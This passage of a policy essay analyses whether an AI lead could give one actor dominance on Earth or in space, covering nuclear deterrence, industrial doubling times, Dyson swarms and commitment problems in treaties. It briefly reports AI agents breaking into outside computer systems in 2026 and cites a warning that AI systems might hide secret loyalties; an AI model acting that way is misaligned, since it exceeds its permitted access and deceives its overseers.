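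Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They move quietly through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, in water that blocks radar, and sometimes collide because they are so hard to detect. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could create false targets by playing recordings of submarines under water. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed even one could fail.

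Missiles on trucks look more vulnerable, because AI is good at finding patterns in large collections of images and could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. But a government can cheaply hang netting over roads, build decoys or make its launchers drive faster, and none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Critics of Golden Dome expect missile defence to be very costly, and it is at a disadvantage against decoys, which usually cost much less than the interceptors they use up.

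Both guests were least certain about attacks on command networks, where AI-assisted hacking might delay a response. Some retaliation could still follow a successful attack. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order them to retaliate if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to launch a response if its leaders were dead.

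The main difficulty for an attacker is that it must be nearly certain of success against every target at once. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

In practice, errors would not be independent, because one unnoticed type of decoy could fool the system everywhere. The attacker also could never rehearse the whole operation. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. She doubted he would believe it, or be sure enough to act on it.

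An attacker might accept destroying only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy described a long-running dispute among nuclear strategists over whether that would be worthwhile. Most academics think destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because retaliation with the other 10% would still be catastrophic. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who accepted that view, and who thought winning would bring control of the whole future, might take a risk that earlier presidents refused.

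The guests acknowledged that rapid progress in AI is the main threat to their conclusion. Winter-Levy said that if AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt, there will be "windows of vulnerability" in which an attack might work. The most dangerous advance would be in processing intelligence that a country already collects, because its rivals might never notice it, whereas they would almost certainly notice large numbers of new sensors in the ocean. During the Cold War the United States was at times surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

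Winter-Levy still expected armies and governments to absorb new technology more slowly than laboratories produce it, especially when a mistake could mean national destruction. Pimpale (2026) is more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that a large AI lead could weaken deterrence, and that a successful first strike could begin and end a great-power war within hours, leaving the victim at the attacker's mercy. The two positions differ mainly on how large and sudden the lead would be. If rivals stay within a few months of each other and research speeds up tenfold, the guests' case is much stronger. If one country gains the equivalent of a fifty-year lead without others noticing, nobody has good grounds for confidence either way.

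Even a capable leader might hold back. For several years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. Similar restraint would not prevent date A, because that date depends on what the leader could do.

### Strong but still deterred

Date A is most likely if research speeds up at least fiftyfold while one country is at least several months ahead, does a large share of the research itself and keeps the results from rivals. Its government, or a group that has taken over the government, would also have to control foreign sales and have a way to neutralise every surviving nuclear force before other governments understood what was happening. Each condition is possible, but meeting all of them at once is hard, and neutralising the nuclear forces is the hardest. A country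 that couldn't do that could produce nine-tenths of world output and still fall short of Bostrom's standard.

Partial dominance of this kind already exists on a smaller scale. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together produce about 1,000 times as much as North Korea. Neither advantage has let the United States dictate to Russia or North Korea on matters they care about deeply. As Winter-Levy put it, nuclear weapons turn such contests into a "balance of nerves", which depends on who is more willing to risk escalation. A nuclear threat is most credible when the country making it is defending its territory or the survival of its government.

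Russia's nuclear weapons could probably deter an invasion by a country with 100 times its output, but few people would believe a Russian threat to start a nuclear war because that country had begun to mine an asteroid. The leading country could take one asteroid after another, and no single step would justify the risk. A nuclear rival would have a better chance of stopping the leader if it objected to the whole programme at the outset, on the ground that a monopoly of space would eventually threaten its survival. Even then, it would have to convince the leader that it would rather risk its own cities now than face that danger decades later.

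Countries without nuclear weapons would be in an even weaker position. Brazil or Indonesia could not deter the leader at all, and Germany and Japan would depend on allies, one of which might be the leader. For all these countries, the chance to negotiate could end well before date A, as soon as the leader no longer needed their factories, suppliers or votes in a trading bloc.

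## How much time separates dominance on Earth from industry in space

A country that expects to lose its leverage needs to know roughly when that will happen, and whether factories in space will come before or after. Nobody can predict the calendar years of dates A, B and C with much confidence. It is easier to count how many times an industry would have to double in size to reach each date, and then estimate how long a doubling takes.

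### Nine doublings on Earth

In Davidson's Forethought post, a single company that starts with $1 trillion of machinery needs nine doublings to pass the $400 trillion owned by everyone else on Earth. The company gets a monopoly on AI by being the first to automate AI research. It then buys most of the world's AI chips, because it can use them more productively than anyone else or because investors flock to it. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. Earth's energy limits would not stop this growth, since the world's total stock of machinery would only a little more than double.

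The count assumes that no one else's capital grows. If everyone else's capital grew at half the company's pace, the company would need about 17 doublings. A country with the same monopoly and a quarter of the world's capital would only have to triple its stock, which takes fewer than two doublings. Owning more than half of the world's capital also falls short of Bostrom's standard. Nine doublings is therefore a rough stand-in for date A, probably too few for a company with growing rivals and too many for a large country.

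Date A might take even less growth to reach if technology counts for more than size. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a set of notes for an interview with Davidson and MacAskill, includes the claim that a country with twice its rival's output could have a thirty-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The reasoning is presumably that economies have doubled about every thirty years, so the larger country is where its rival would be thirty years later. In the earlier example of two blocs with 60 and 40 units of output, the larger bloc has twice the smaller's output after five years, when the larger has doubled its own output only once. But the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, which by this rule would put American weapons about a century ahead of Russian ones, and they plainly are not. The rule could hold only where a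 country is larger because its technology is better.

### Forty-seven doublings in space

Kokotajlo made a similar calculation for space in his exchange with Stone. He imagined a colony of 10⁹ kg, or a million tonnes, that grows until it has used up Mercury, which he put at roughly 10²³ kg. That is a 10¹⁴-fold increase, or about 47 doublings. He pointed out that this would take about four years at one doubling a month. He left out limits such as heat, which he thought builders might avoid by dismantling many cold asteroids instead. The asteroid belt has about a fortieth of the mass he gave for Mercury, so a colony that used only asteroids would stop about five doublings earlier.

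| Doubling time | Company passes the rest of the world (9 doublings) | Colony reaches Mercury's mass (47 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 9 months | 4 years |
| One year | 9 years | 47 years |
| Five years | 45 years | 235 years |

The colony takes about five times as long as the company in every row. Faster growth makes both events happen sooner, but on its own it does not change which comes first.

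The difference between the two columns is not the gap between dates A and B. Kokotajlo's count starts well after date B, because nobody could quickly put a million tonnes of machinery into space. Launching the colony would take seven to 33 years at the high-volume flight rates Fair Observer gives for Starship, with 100 to 150 tonnes per flight. Those payloads also reach only low Earth orbit, and a ship bound for an asteroid would need extra flights to refuel it.

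A builder would more likely send a first factory of 1,000 tonnes, which seven Starships could lift, and let it copy itself. The factory would reach Kokotajlo's million tonnes after ten doublings, so using up Mercury would take about 57 doublings in total.

### Delays that growth does not shorten

An economy that doubled every month could soon build plenty of rockets, but it could do much less to shorten travel times. The most fuel-efficient route to Ceres, the largest asteroid, takes about 15 months. That trip lasts a quarter of a doubling if industry doubles every five years, 1.3 doublings if it doubles every year, and 15 if it doubles every month. In the last case, industry on Earth would hit the highest possible limit on its energy use, all the sunlight that reaches the planet, before the first mining craft arrived. A faster route would save some time but use much more fuel.

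The Moon is a few days' travel from Earth, and a radio signal reaches it in little more than a second, so engineers on Earth could direct repairs there in near real time. The faster industry grows, the stronger the reason to build the first self-copying factory on the Moon.

Suppose engineers need a fixed five or ten years, from the day the company starts to grow, to get a self-copying factory working in space. Both figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the delay affects whether dominance on Earth or industry in space comes first.

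| Doubling time on Earth | Company reaches date A after | If date B takes 5 years | If date B takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 9 months | A first by about 4 years | A first by about 9 years |
| One year | 9 years | B first by 4 years | A first by 1 year |
| Five years | 45 years | B first by 40 years | B first by 35 years |

With a five-year delay, the company reaches date A before date B only if its machinery doubles about every seven months or faster. A country that needed two doublings would reach date A before date B at any doubling time below two and a half years. Date A is therefore more likely to precede date B when growth is fast and when the leader is already large. The bottom row is hardly realistic for a company, because no company would keep a monopoly on AI for 45 years. If growth were that slow, the company would never reach date A.

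Governments could also change the order on purpose. Several technology leaders called for slower frontier AI research after a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Parrack argued in Forethought's newsletter that the United States could probably slow down without losing its main advantage over China, which is about nine times as much computing power for AI, not the few months by which its models lead. The slowdown he described would cap research while companies went on using the AI they already had. Such a cap would delay date A, but rocket engineers could carry on as before, so date A would fall closer to date B or after it.

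### How fast industry could double

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages of industrial growth. In the first, AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If "a few" means three to five, output doubles every 11 to 18 months. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, where very small machines build structures to order.

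Binder's estimate of one doubling a year agrees with the figure for the second stage. According to Forethought's notes on its interview with him, his estimate holds even under heavy regulation. The two methods differ, so their agreement is some reason to trust the figure. But both estimates are for an economy that already has capable robots and uses them with roughly present-day production methods. Neither includes the years people would need to design and build the first generation of robots.

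Davidson's doubts about monthly doubling applied to AI at about human level. He revised his view because the company would probably go through a software intelligence explosion first, in which its AI would repeatedly improve its own software on the chips it already had. The AI that then began building factories would be well above human level, though Davidson gives no new doubling time.

Better AI could shorten the doubling time by learning more from each machine. In many industries, a product's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. Suppose human-level AI would get robots to copy themselves monthly once it had built 100 billion of them. A superintelligence that learned ten times as much from each robot would reach the same point at ten billion, 3.3 doublings sooner. That gain would come only once, and afterwards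 the doubling time would fall with production at the old rate. The same AI would also design better factories for space. It would shorten every stage except the journey, so Davidson's revision makes it more likely that date A comes first.

The doubling time would also keep changing, which the tables above ignore. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year, each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, and none takes less than a month. The company then needs about 4.3 years for its nine doublings. A space factory that started then with the company's technology would have an initial doubling time of seven weeks. If nothing else limited it, its 57 doublings would take under five years, compared with 57 years at a constant one doubling a year. The late start would put it at little disadvantage, because industry on Earth would already have gone through the slow doublings. Anyone who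 expected a long, gradual build-up in space to give them time to react might have very little time.

### How long a swarm would take to build

Estimates for a complete Dyson swarm usually start from Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 plan for turning Mercury into solar collectors. By Stone's account, the whole project takes about 36 years. Fitting Kokotajlo's 47 doublings into that time would mean one about every nine months, although the plan does not start from a colony of the size he uses.

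Stone objects to the plan's five-year construction time for each collector. He also thinks that nobody is likely to dismantle Mercury, and he points out that the plan leaves out the cost of refining the material and building the infrastructure.

A rough calculation supports his figure of five years. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,100 watts per square metre, so a collector that turned a fifth of it into electricity would produce about 1,800. If the collector weighed as much as half a millimetre of iron, each square metre would have a mass of 3.9 kg, and lifting that off Mercury takes about 35 million joules. Even if only a tenth of the collector's power went into lifting, it would supply that energy in just over two days. If refining and other work took another ten times as much energy, it would still need only about three and a half weeks. Energy needs therefore would not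 make the work take as long as five years. The speed of the factories would matter more, as it would on Earth. Stone suggested that a shortage of some ingredient could also be a limit, such as the rare materials in onboard computers or the argon that ion thrusters use as propellant.

Stone's own estimate of 20 to 60 years for a complete swarm has much weaker support. When a reader asked where it came from, he agreed that it "comes out of nowhere" and was not well justified in his essay. He had based it mostly on his unpublished version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, and he asked readers to treat it as the subjective opinion of someone who had spent a fair amount of time on the subject. He had also talked to Sandberg and other researchers but did not know whether they would endorse it.

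The range also conflicts with his suggestion, later in the same exchange, that making a collector would take days or weeks. Spreading 47 doublings over 20 to 60 years means only one every five to 15 months. At one doubling a week, the colony would reach Mercury's mass in 11 months. If he is right about the factories, his lower limit of 20 years is far too high, unless heat, travel or a scarce material slows the work.

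### When a lead in space becomes permanent

Most of the 57 doublings may not matter for the balance of power. An actor could have more energy than everyone on Earth while its swarm still covered only a tiny fraction of the area around the Sun. The doubling counts below start from a 1,000-tonne factory and assume the same collectors as before, at Earth's distance from the Sun.

| Size of the space industry | Doublings | At one month each | At one year each |
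|---|---|---|---|
| A million tonnes, Kokotajlo's starting colony | 10 | 10 months | 10 years |
| Collectors that match present world energy use | 18 | 1.5 years | 18 years |
| Collectors that match Earth's supply at the 1% limit on waste heat | 25 | 2 years | 25 years |
| The whole asteroid belt | 51 | 4 years | 51 years |
| All of Mercury | 57 | 5 years | 57 years |

The second and third rows assume that nearly all of the mass goes into collectors. If only 1% did and the rest went into mines, factories and spacecraft, each row would require about seven more doublings. Even then, after 32 doublings the owner would have as much power as Earth could safely produce, with 25 doublings still to go.

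Matching Earth's energy would not make the owner's position permanent if a rival had a swarm of similar size. Date C depends on the gap in size between the two swarms. If two countries start a year apart and their swarms grow equally fast, the leader's is about 4,000 times as large with monthly doubling, twice as large with annual doubling and only 15% larger with doubling every five years. With monthly doubling, a leader might reach date C within a year or two of date B. With doubling every five years, a late starter could stay in contention for decades.

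A leader could also bring date C forward by keeping rivals on the ground. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, distinguish soft lock-out (taking scarce assets such as the best orbits and lunar sites) from hard lock-out (using force). According to the summary in Forethought's newsletter, soft lock-out would add 5% to 7% to the cost of a rival's $1 trillion build. A rival whose industry doubled every year could make that up in four to five weeks of growth, so soft lock-out would hardly move date C.

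Hard lock-out, in which the leader blocks rivals' launches by force, could change this gap a great deal. The researchers estimate that a network of interceptors that could attempt this would cost $150 billion to $390 billion, or $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years, which the United States could afford. Their estimate assumes that rivals launch from today's fixed sites. Rivals could respond by launching many rockets at once, destroying the interceptors or threatening war on Earth. To gain lasting dominance, the leader would have to keep blocking launches until its own space industry was large enough for it to outgrow the rest of the world.

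They put the chance of dominance through lock-out at about 5%. They give about 85% to a large lead in space that a well-resourced rival could still close, and about 10% to a balance of power in space that reflects the one on Earth. Stone's earlier essay attributed about 30% of the long-term future to the contest for the Sun. The two estimates do not directly contradict each other, because the 5% covers only lock-out and the paper leaves room for other routes to dominance. All these figures are judgements, but the newer estimates come with a worked-out mechanism and prices.

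### Who could use the time

If industry doubles every few months, date A probably comes years before date B. The dominant actor could spend those years working out what it wanted from the Solar System, taking advice from its AI systems or planning its first mines. Other governments could make requests but would have nothing to trade. In Davidson's company case, they would have leverage only during the months when the company was first pulling ahead in AI and the nine months or so when its machinery was multiplying. The company's own government would have the most effective leverage if it could still regulate the company or take it over.

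Space industry could begin before any country dominates Earth if AI research slowed down, if robots became good enough to build mines before AI reached human level, or if industry doubled no faster than about once a year. Several countries would then still have armies, factories and rockets when the first self-copying machines started work. At one doubling a year, collectors in space would take 18 years to match present world energy use, which is enough time to negotiate a treaty. The United States and China could use that time best, since both could threaten to build in space themselves. Countries without rockets could still withhold parts or refuse to recognise claims.

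That time would shrink as the first builder grew, and governments might not notice when it began to run out. The proposed 1% rule would give poor warning, because the space industry already makes up about 0.6% of the world economy, according to the Forethought newsletter, mostly through services such as communications and navigation. Space could also help bring about date A. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. If it could, a country ahead in space might become dominant on Earth while the others were still discussing asteroids.

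Perhaps nobody becomes dominant, because rivals copy quickly, nuclear deterrence holds and rivals can still catch up in space. Talks would then have no fixed deadline, and the countries able to keep up would have leverage throughout. One of them might gain ground by waiting. The notes for Forethought's interview about the physical world raise the possibility that a country could lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial one. If the AI leader's industry doubled every 12 months and its rival's every nine, the rival's industry would grow eightfold relative to the leader's in nine years. That would give the AI leader good reason to settle early and the rival good reason to delay.

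Even with this ordering, smaller countries would face a deadline. If a country began its space industry ten years after the leaders and all of their industries doubled every year, its industry would remain about a thousand times smaller than theirs. The country would have the most to offer before the leaders started building, while they still wanted its components, launch sites or support for their claims.

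## Whether agreements can be made, or will hold, once one side dominates

Offering components, launch sites or support for a claim is useful only if the other side keeps its promises after receiving them. Suppose a small country supplies parts for the first lunar factories in return for 1% of everything the factories later produce. Once the factories can make those parts, their owner no longer needs the supplier and could stop handing over the 1%. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep it. It is the main reason to think that negotiation ends at date A, and it suggests that much of the value of negotiating disappears before then.

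### Why promises fail when power shifts

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why governments fight when war destroys things both sides could have shared. He found two explanations that hold even for rational leaders. They may misjudge each other because each side has reasons to bluff and to hide its strength. Or they may know which deal would suit them both but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

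Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a promise that the other should believe. People often learn to cooperate through repeated dealings, but that doesn't help here, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person is killed and can't respond.

Shifting power creates the same difficulty between countries, and Fearon's model shows why a declining rival may attack even if the rising country offers compensation. In an illustration of the model, a prize yields one unit of value a year, and both countries discount the future so that the whole stream is worth ten units today. The rising country would have a 50% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance from next year on. War would cost its rival one unit.

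If the rival fights now, it can expect half of ten units, minus one, or four. If it waits, the rising country can give it at most this year's whole unit. Next year, fighting would be worth a tenth of ten units, minus one, or nothing, so the rival would have to accept nothing from then on. Four is better than one, so the rival attacks, although both countries would have done better with an even split every year than with war.

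The rival in this model fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than an attack. Fearon thinks this helps explain why German leaders took such risks in 1914, when they feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to the years before one state develops superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of war.

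Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a deal must break down if, before the next round of bargaining, the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than the war would destroy. If war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the threshold is an increase of d/(1 − d) in the rising side's chance of victory.

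| Share of the prize that war would destroy | Shift in one round that breaks a deal |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 points |
| 15% | more than 18 points |
| 30% | more than 43 points |
| 50% or more | no shift is large enough |

A round is the time the two sides need to make an offer and carry it out. If war would destroy 15% of the prize, a 40-point shift in power within one round rules out a deal, but the same shift spread evenly over four rounds does not. When the shift is spread out, the declining side can accept compensation in each round while it is still strong enough to object. Treaties take years to negotiate, so if AI advances rapidly, the whole shift could happen within one round. Slowing the research or speeding up the diplomacy would help.

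The last row resembles a contest between nuclear powers. The weaker side has no reason to start a war, however fast its position weakens, but this does not make the stronger side's promises more reliable.

Only one country can hold dominance, but Powell shows that two rivals could still share the chance of getting it. They could draw lots, with the same odds as the war they would otherwise fight, and both would expect to do better because they would avoid the destruction. The real difficulty is that the loser would have to accept the result, and the winner would have to stay within whatever limits they had agreed.

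### How the chance narrows before date A

A country's prospects in a negotiation depend on how predictable the outcome of the race has become. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Two parties divide a prize of 1, and each values a share s at √s, as in the earlier example of a race to superintelligence. Without a deal, the leader takes the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise the laggard takes it.

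The leader values this gamble at p, so it should accept any share of at least p². The laggard values it at 1 − p, so it should accept any share of at least (1 − p)². The laggard's share in a deal can therefore be anywhere from (1 − p)² to 1 − p².

| Leader's chance of taking everything | Least the laggard would accept | Most the leader would give |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 70% | 9% | 51% |
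| 80% | 4% | 36% |
| 90% | 1% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 2% |

The laggard loses most of its opportunity while the race is still undecided. Its best possible share falls from 75% to 19% as the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%, though nobody is dominant at either point. The decline ends at Date A. A government that waited until it was sure of losing could bargain for only about 2%.

The square root is only one way to describe diminishing returns. If both parties valued a share at its fourth root, which would make them more averse to ending up with nothing, the laggard could hope for 34% when the leader's chance was 90%. At 99%, the laggard could still hope for only 4%.

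Even 2% of the Sun's output would make a country extremely rich, but it would not make the country safe from a neighbour with the other 98%.

The table also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If the leader puts its own chance at 90% and the laggard thinks the race is even, the leader wants at least 81% and the laggard at least 25%, so no division satisfies both. Fearon describes a similar disagreement before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and made no real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chance at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once.

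Japan could not correct Russia's underestimate of its army. Russia would not have believed a boast about the army's quality, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A government with a powerful unreleased AI system would have the same difficulty, since showing rivals what the system can do would help them copy it or defend against it. A deal may thus fail while the race is still open because the two sides disagree about who is ahead.

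### Deals after dominance

A dominant actor might still agree to share, mainly because it would lose so little by doing so. On the square-root measure, an actor that owned everything and gave away 1% would lose only half a percent of the value it held, while the recipient would gain a tenth of the value the dominant actor started with. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that enormous gains could make decision-makers care much less about getting a slightly larger share.

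But the leader would still need a reason to give, even if giving took little of its wealth. Rich countries face a similar choice today, and almost all of them give less than 1% of their national income in foreign aid. The leader could also supply energy from its own collectors instead of giving collectors away, which would let it cut off the supply.

Powell's model gives a rough measure of how much of such a gift would last. A stronger party can credibly promise only what it could not secure for itself by fighting. If the leader were certain to win but would destroy 2% of the prize by fighting, it could credibly promise 2%, and if it could take everything without any loss, it could credibly promise nothing.

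A share would then last longest where it was hardest to seize. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, a settlement around another star would be safer than an asteroid next to the leader's mines. But a weaker country would first have to get there, and the leader could stop it from leaving.

Divisions inside the leading country are another reason for hope, because its companies, legislators and voters might want a deal that its government did not, and foreigners could bargain with them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how, for a time after 1945, influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on atomic weapons.

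That influence might not survive if a ruler's armies and bureaucracies were automated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that almost every American might now agree that no small group should seize the government, but that people who saw a chance to join such a group would become less willing to restrict it. Legislators and voters would thus lose their leverage over the leader, much as foreign countries would.

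Factions can also undo a deal. Powell notes that one Congress cannot bind another, and that rival groups within a country may fight over shares that neither can guarantee to the other. A divided leading country is more likely to make an offer than a united one, but its later leaders are also more likely to withdraw it.

AI might make promises easier to trust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines two countries whose automated armies can verifiably obey a treaty, or "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement. Such arrangements could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. The paper also imagines AI negotiators that examine each side's secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. Such negotiators could have shown Russia how strong the Japanese army was without revealing Japan's war plan.

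These tools would have to be ready before date A, because afterward the leader would have little reason to install anything that restricted it. If a treaty bot were strong enough to stop the leader, the leader would not be dominant in Bostrom's sense, and a weaker bot could only report a breach. The weaker country would also have to check software written by a more advanced developer, and Forethought warns that AI systems might carry secret loyalties that nobody could detect.

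Commitment technology could help a weaker country more directly. In Fearon's model, the declining side would keep its bargaining power if it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in. AI might let a nuclear power commit irrevocably to retaliate if another country monopolized the asteroids, a threat that no sensible government would otherwise carry out. But the leading country might not believe the threat, or might already have bound itself to go ahead, and the two countries could then be locked into a war that neither wanted.

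### A treaty signed during a race

Few historical cases test whether an early treaty binds a later winner, and the Outer Space Treaty comes closest. In 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union each landed a robotic craft on the Moon, and neither could be sure which would land people there first. That June, both proposed draft treaties. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, but the United States accepted the Soviet version, which covered all of outer space. The treaty opened for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before the Apollo 11 landing.

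Each government gave up the chance to claim the Moon and no longer had to fear that its rival would. The square-root example predicts this outcome for a race with even odds. The United States won the race and kept its word, with Congress stating in a 1969 law that planting the American flag on the Moon was not a claim of sovereignty.

However, the United States gave up little by leaving the Moon unclaimed, because neither country could mine it or maintain a base there. The Soviet Union also still had its nuclear arsenal after losing the race, so the United States was far from date A. When space mining later began to look practical, the United States adopted the interpretation of the treaty that lets companies own what they extract. A future winner could likewise keep a treaty's text and change what it means in practice.

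The 1979 Moon Agreement came after the race to the Moon, and the largest space powers never joined it. This fits the idea that governments make concessions more readily while the outcome is uncertain, although those powers may have had other reasons to stay out.

80,000 Hours suggests another reason why the 1967 treaty was possible. A country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive into the distant future, so it should care less about gains that lie far ahead. On such questions, governments might vote for the option that suits others, because doing so shows goodwill and gives up little they care about. The organisation adds that governments do not obviously behave this way in practice. If this explanation is right, agreement becomes harder as space industry gets closer, even if nobody becomes dominant on Earth.

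### An offer from the holder of a monopoly

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed to put all atomic energy work under international control. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all dangerous work, starting with the mining of uranium and thorium, and would inspect and license the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block it.

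The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its technical knowledge only after this system was working, with its punishments in place. Baruch said that before a country gave up any winning weapon, it "must have more than words to reassure it". An earlier American proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

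The Soviet Union proposed its own plan a few days later. When the commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946, the Soviet delegate abstained on the ground that it did not prohibit the bomb, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Moscow was also unwilling to give up its veto.

Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have put Soviet mines and laboratories under outside control while the United States still had its bombs. If the ban came first, the United States would have given up its monopoly and had to trust the Soviet Union not to build bombs in secret. Fearon's gunslingers face a similar problem, since neither can trust the other not to shoot first.

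A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan, though. According to the introduction to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet papers, Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. In a November 1946 cable, Molotov suggested creating a control body through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined". Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had.

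Writers disagree about when the chance for agreement ended. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* dates it to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. OSTI says the plan had no real chance by early 1947 and that later debate was token. The earlier date is more convincing, because by then both countries were working hard on their own weapons.

The episode shows that a government with a monopoly may offer to give it up. But the American monopoly was not the kind of dominance Bostrom describes. The United States was rapidly bringing its troops home and saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet forces in Europe. Baruch also told the commission that another country might need only several years to build a bomb. A leader that expects to lose its advantage has good reason to trade it for a lasting settlement, but the leader at date A would not expect to lose its advantage.

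Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that atomic weapons are an imperfect guide to AI. Private companies lead the development of AI, and governments would find it harder to verify what others were doing. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas more capable AI has no obvious point at which it stops being useful. The holder of an AI monopoly might therefore expect its lead to keep growing and see less reason to make an offer like Baruch's.

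### When a rule should start to apply

If promises become less reliable as one side pulls ahead, a rule's starting date matters as much as its content. Forethought suggests a trigger when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. That would be too late if date A precedes date B, because the actor the rule was meant to restrain would already be dominant.

Growth on Earth would delay the trigger further. If output on Earth doubled every year for five years while satellite services grew by 10% a year, the space economy's share would fall from about 0.6% to 0.03%. The rule would then be further from taking effect in the years when one country was most likely to become dominant. If output on Earth grew in step with energy use until waste heat reached 1% of incoming sunlight, output would be 96 times its present size, and 1% of it would be almost as large as the whole world economy today.

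A rule that took effect at the start of an intelligence explosion would apply earlier, but the start would be hard to prove because better software leaves few outward signs. Forethought thinks a rival's spies and hackers would probably find out. But the rival government would then have to convince others without revealing its sources, and the accused country could deny it for months.

Parties could avoid this dispute with a rule that applied from the day they signed it and that they could relax only by joint agreement. 80,000 Hours notes that arms control may be easier if nobody has yet built or tested the weapon. Under *The Baruch Plan*, only the international authority could have lawfully done dangerous work, so any other visible operation would have been an unambiguous warning. A ban on extracting more than a small tonnage without joint approval would work in much the same way, because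 other countries could see an unauthorised mining fleet leave Earth. With a 1% threshold, they would have to argue about the statistics behind it.

Forethought also favours agreements that expire unless the parties renew them, because nobody yet knows how best to use space. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, whose temporary status helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that.

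An expiry date has a serious drawback for weaker countries. If a 20-year ban on mining asteroids ended after date A, the dominant actor could refuse to renew it or write the new version alone. A clause that kept the ban in force until the parties agreed on a replacement would at least leave the country that wanted a change with the burden of getting the others to agree. But it would also make the ban less temporary, so it would be harder to get countries to sign.

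Forethought also mentions a law that would expire after computers had done a certain amount of work. That would be worse still, because the law would expire sooner if AI advanced faster, which is when weaker countries would need it most. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a law set to expire after 20 years' worth of computing at today's rate would last a little over three years.

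### Giving up power instead of promising restraint

Fearon's remedy is for the rising country to hand over or limit some of the sources of its strength. It can gain from this, because a rival that isn't losing power has less reason to attack. In the nineteenth century, a great power that gained territory was similarly expected to let the others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. A country leading in AI could give other countries computing power, chip factories or launch sites now, which would be harder to take back than a promise of asteroids later.

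*The Baruch Plan* would have spread plants and stockpiles across the world so that no country held most of them. But Baruch estimated that a country that seized a plant could make a bomb within 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Sharing the means to build advanced AI would carry a similar risk.

To strengthen countries other than the leader, Forethought wants America's democratic allies to build more data centres and make the most advanced chips themselves. These assets would give the allies leverage only while the leader still needed what they produced, or while the allies' own AI was good enough to matter. A data centre that depended on the leader for new chips and software would soon lose much of its value.

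Forethought also hopes that rivals could restrain each other through repeated exchanges. The United States might pledge to build only so many power stations a year, and China might do the same once it saw the pledge kept. This could work while growth is slow and easy to see, because each side can answer a breach before it becomes serious. It stops working when a single breach could be decisive, as with Fearon's gunslingers. If industry doubled every month, a country that cheated unnoticed for six months would have 64 times as much industry as it started with, and its rival might never get a chance to respond.

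### Space clauses in an agreement on AI

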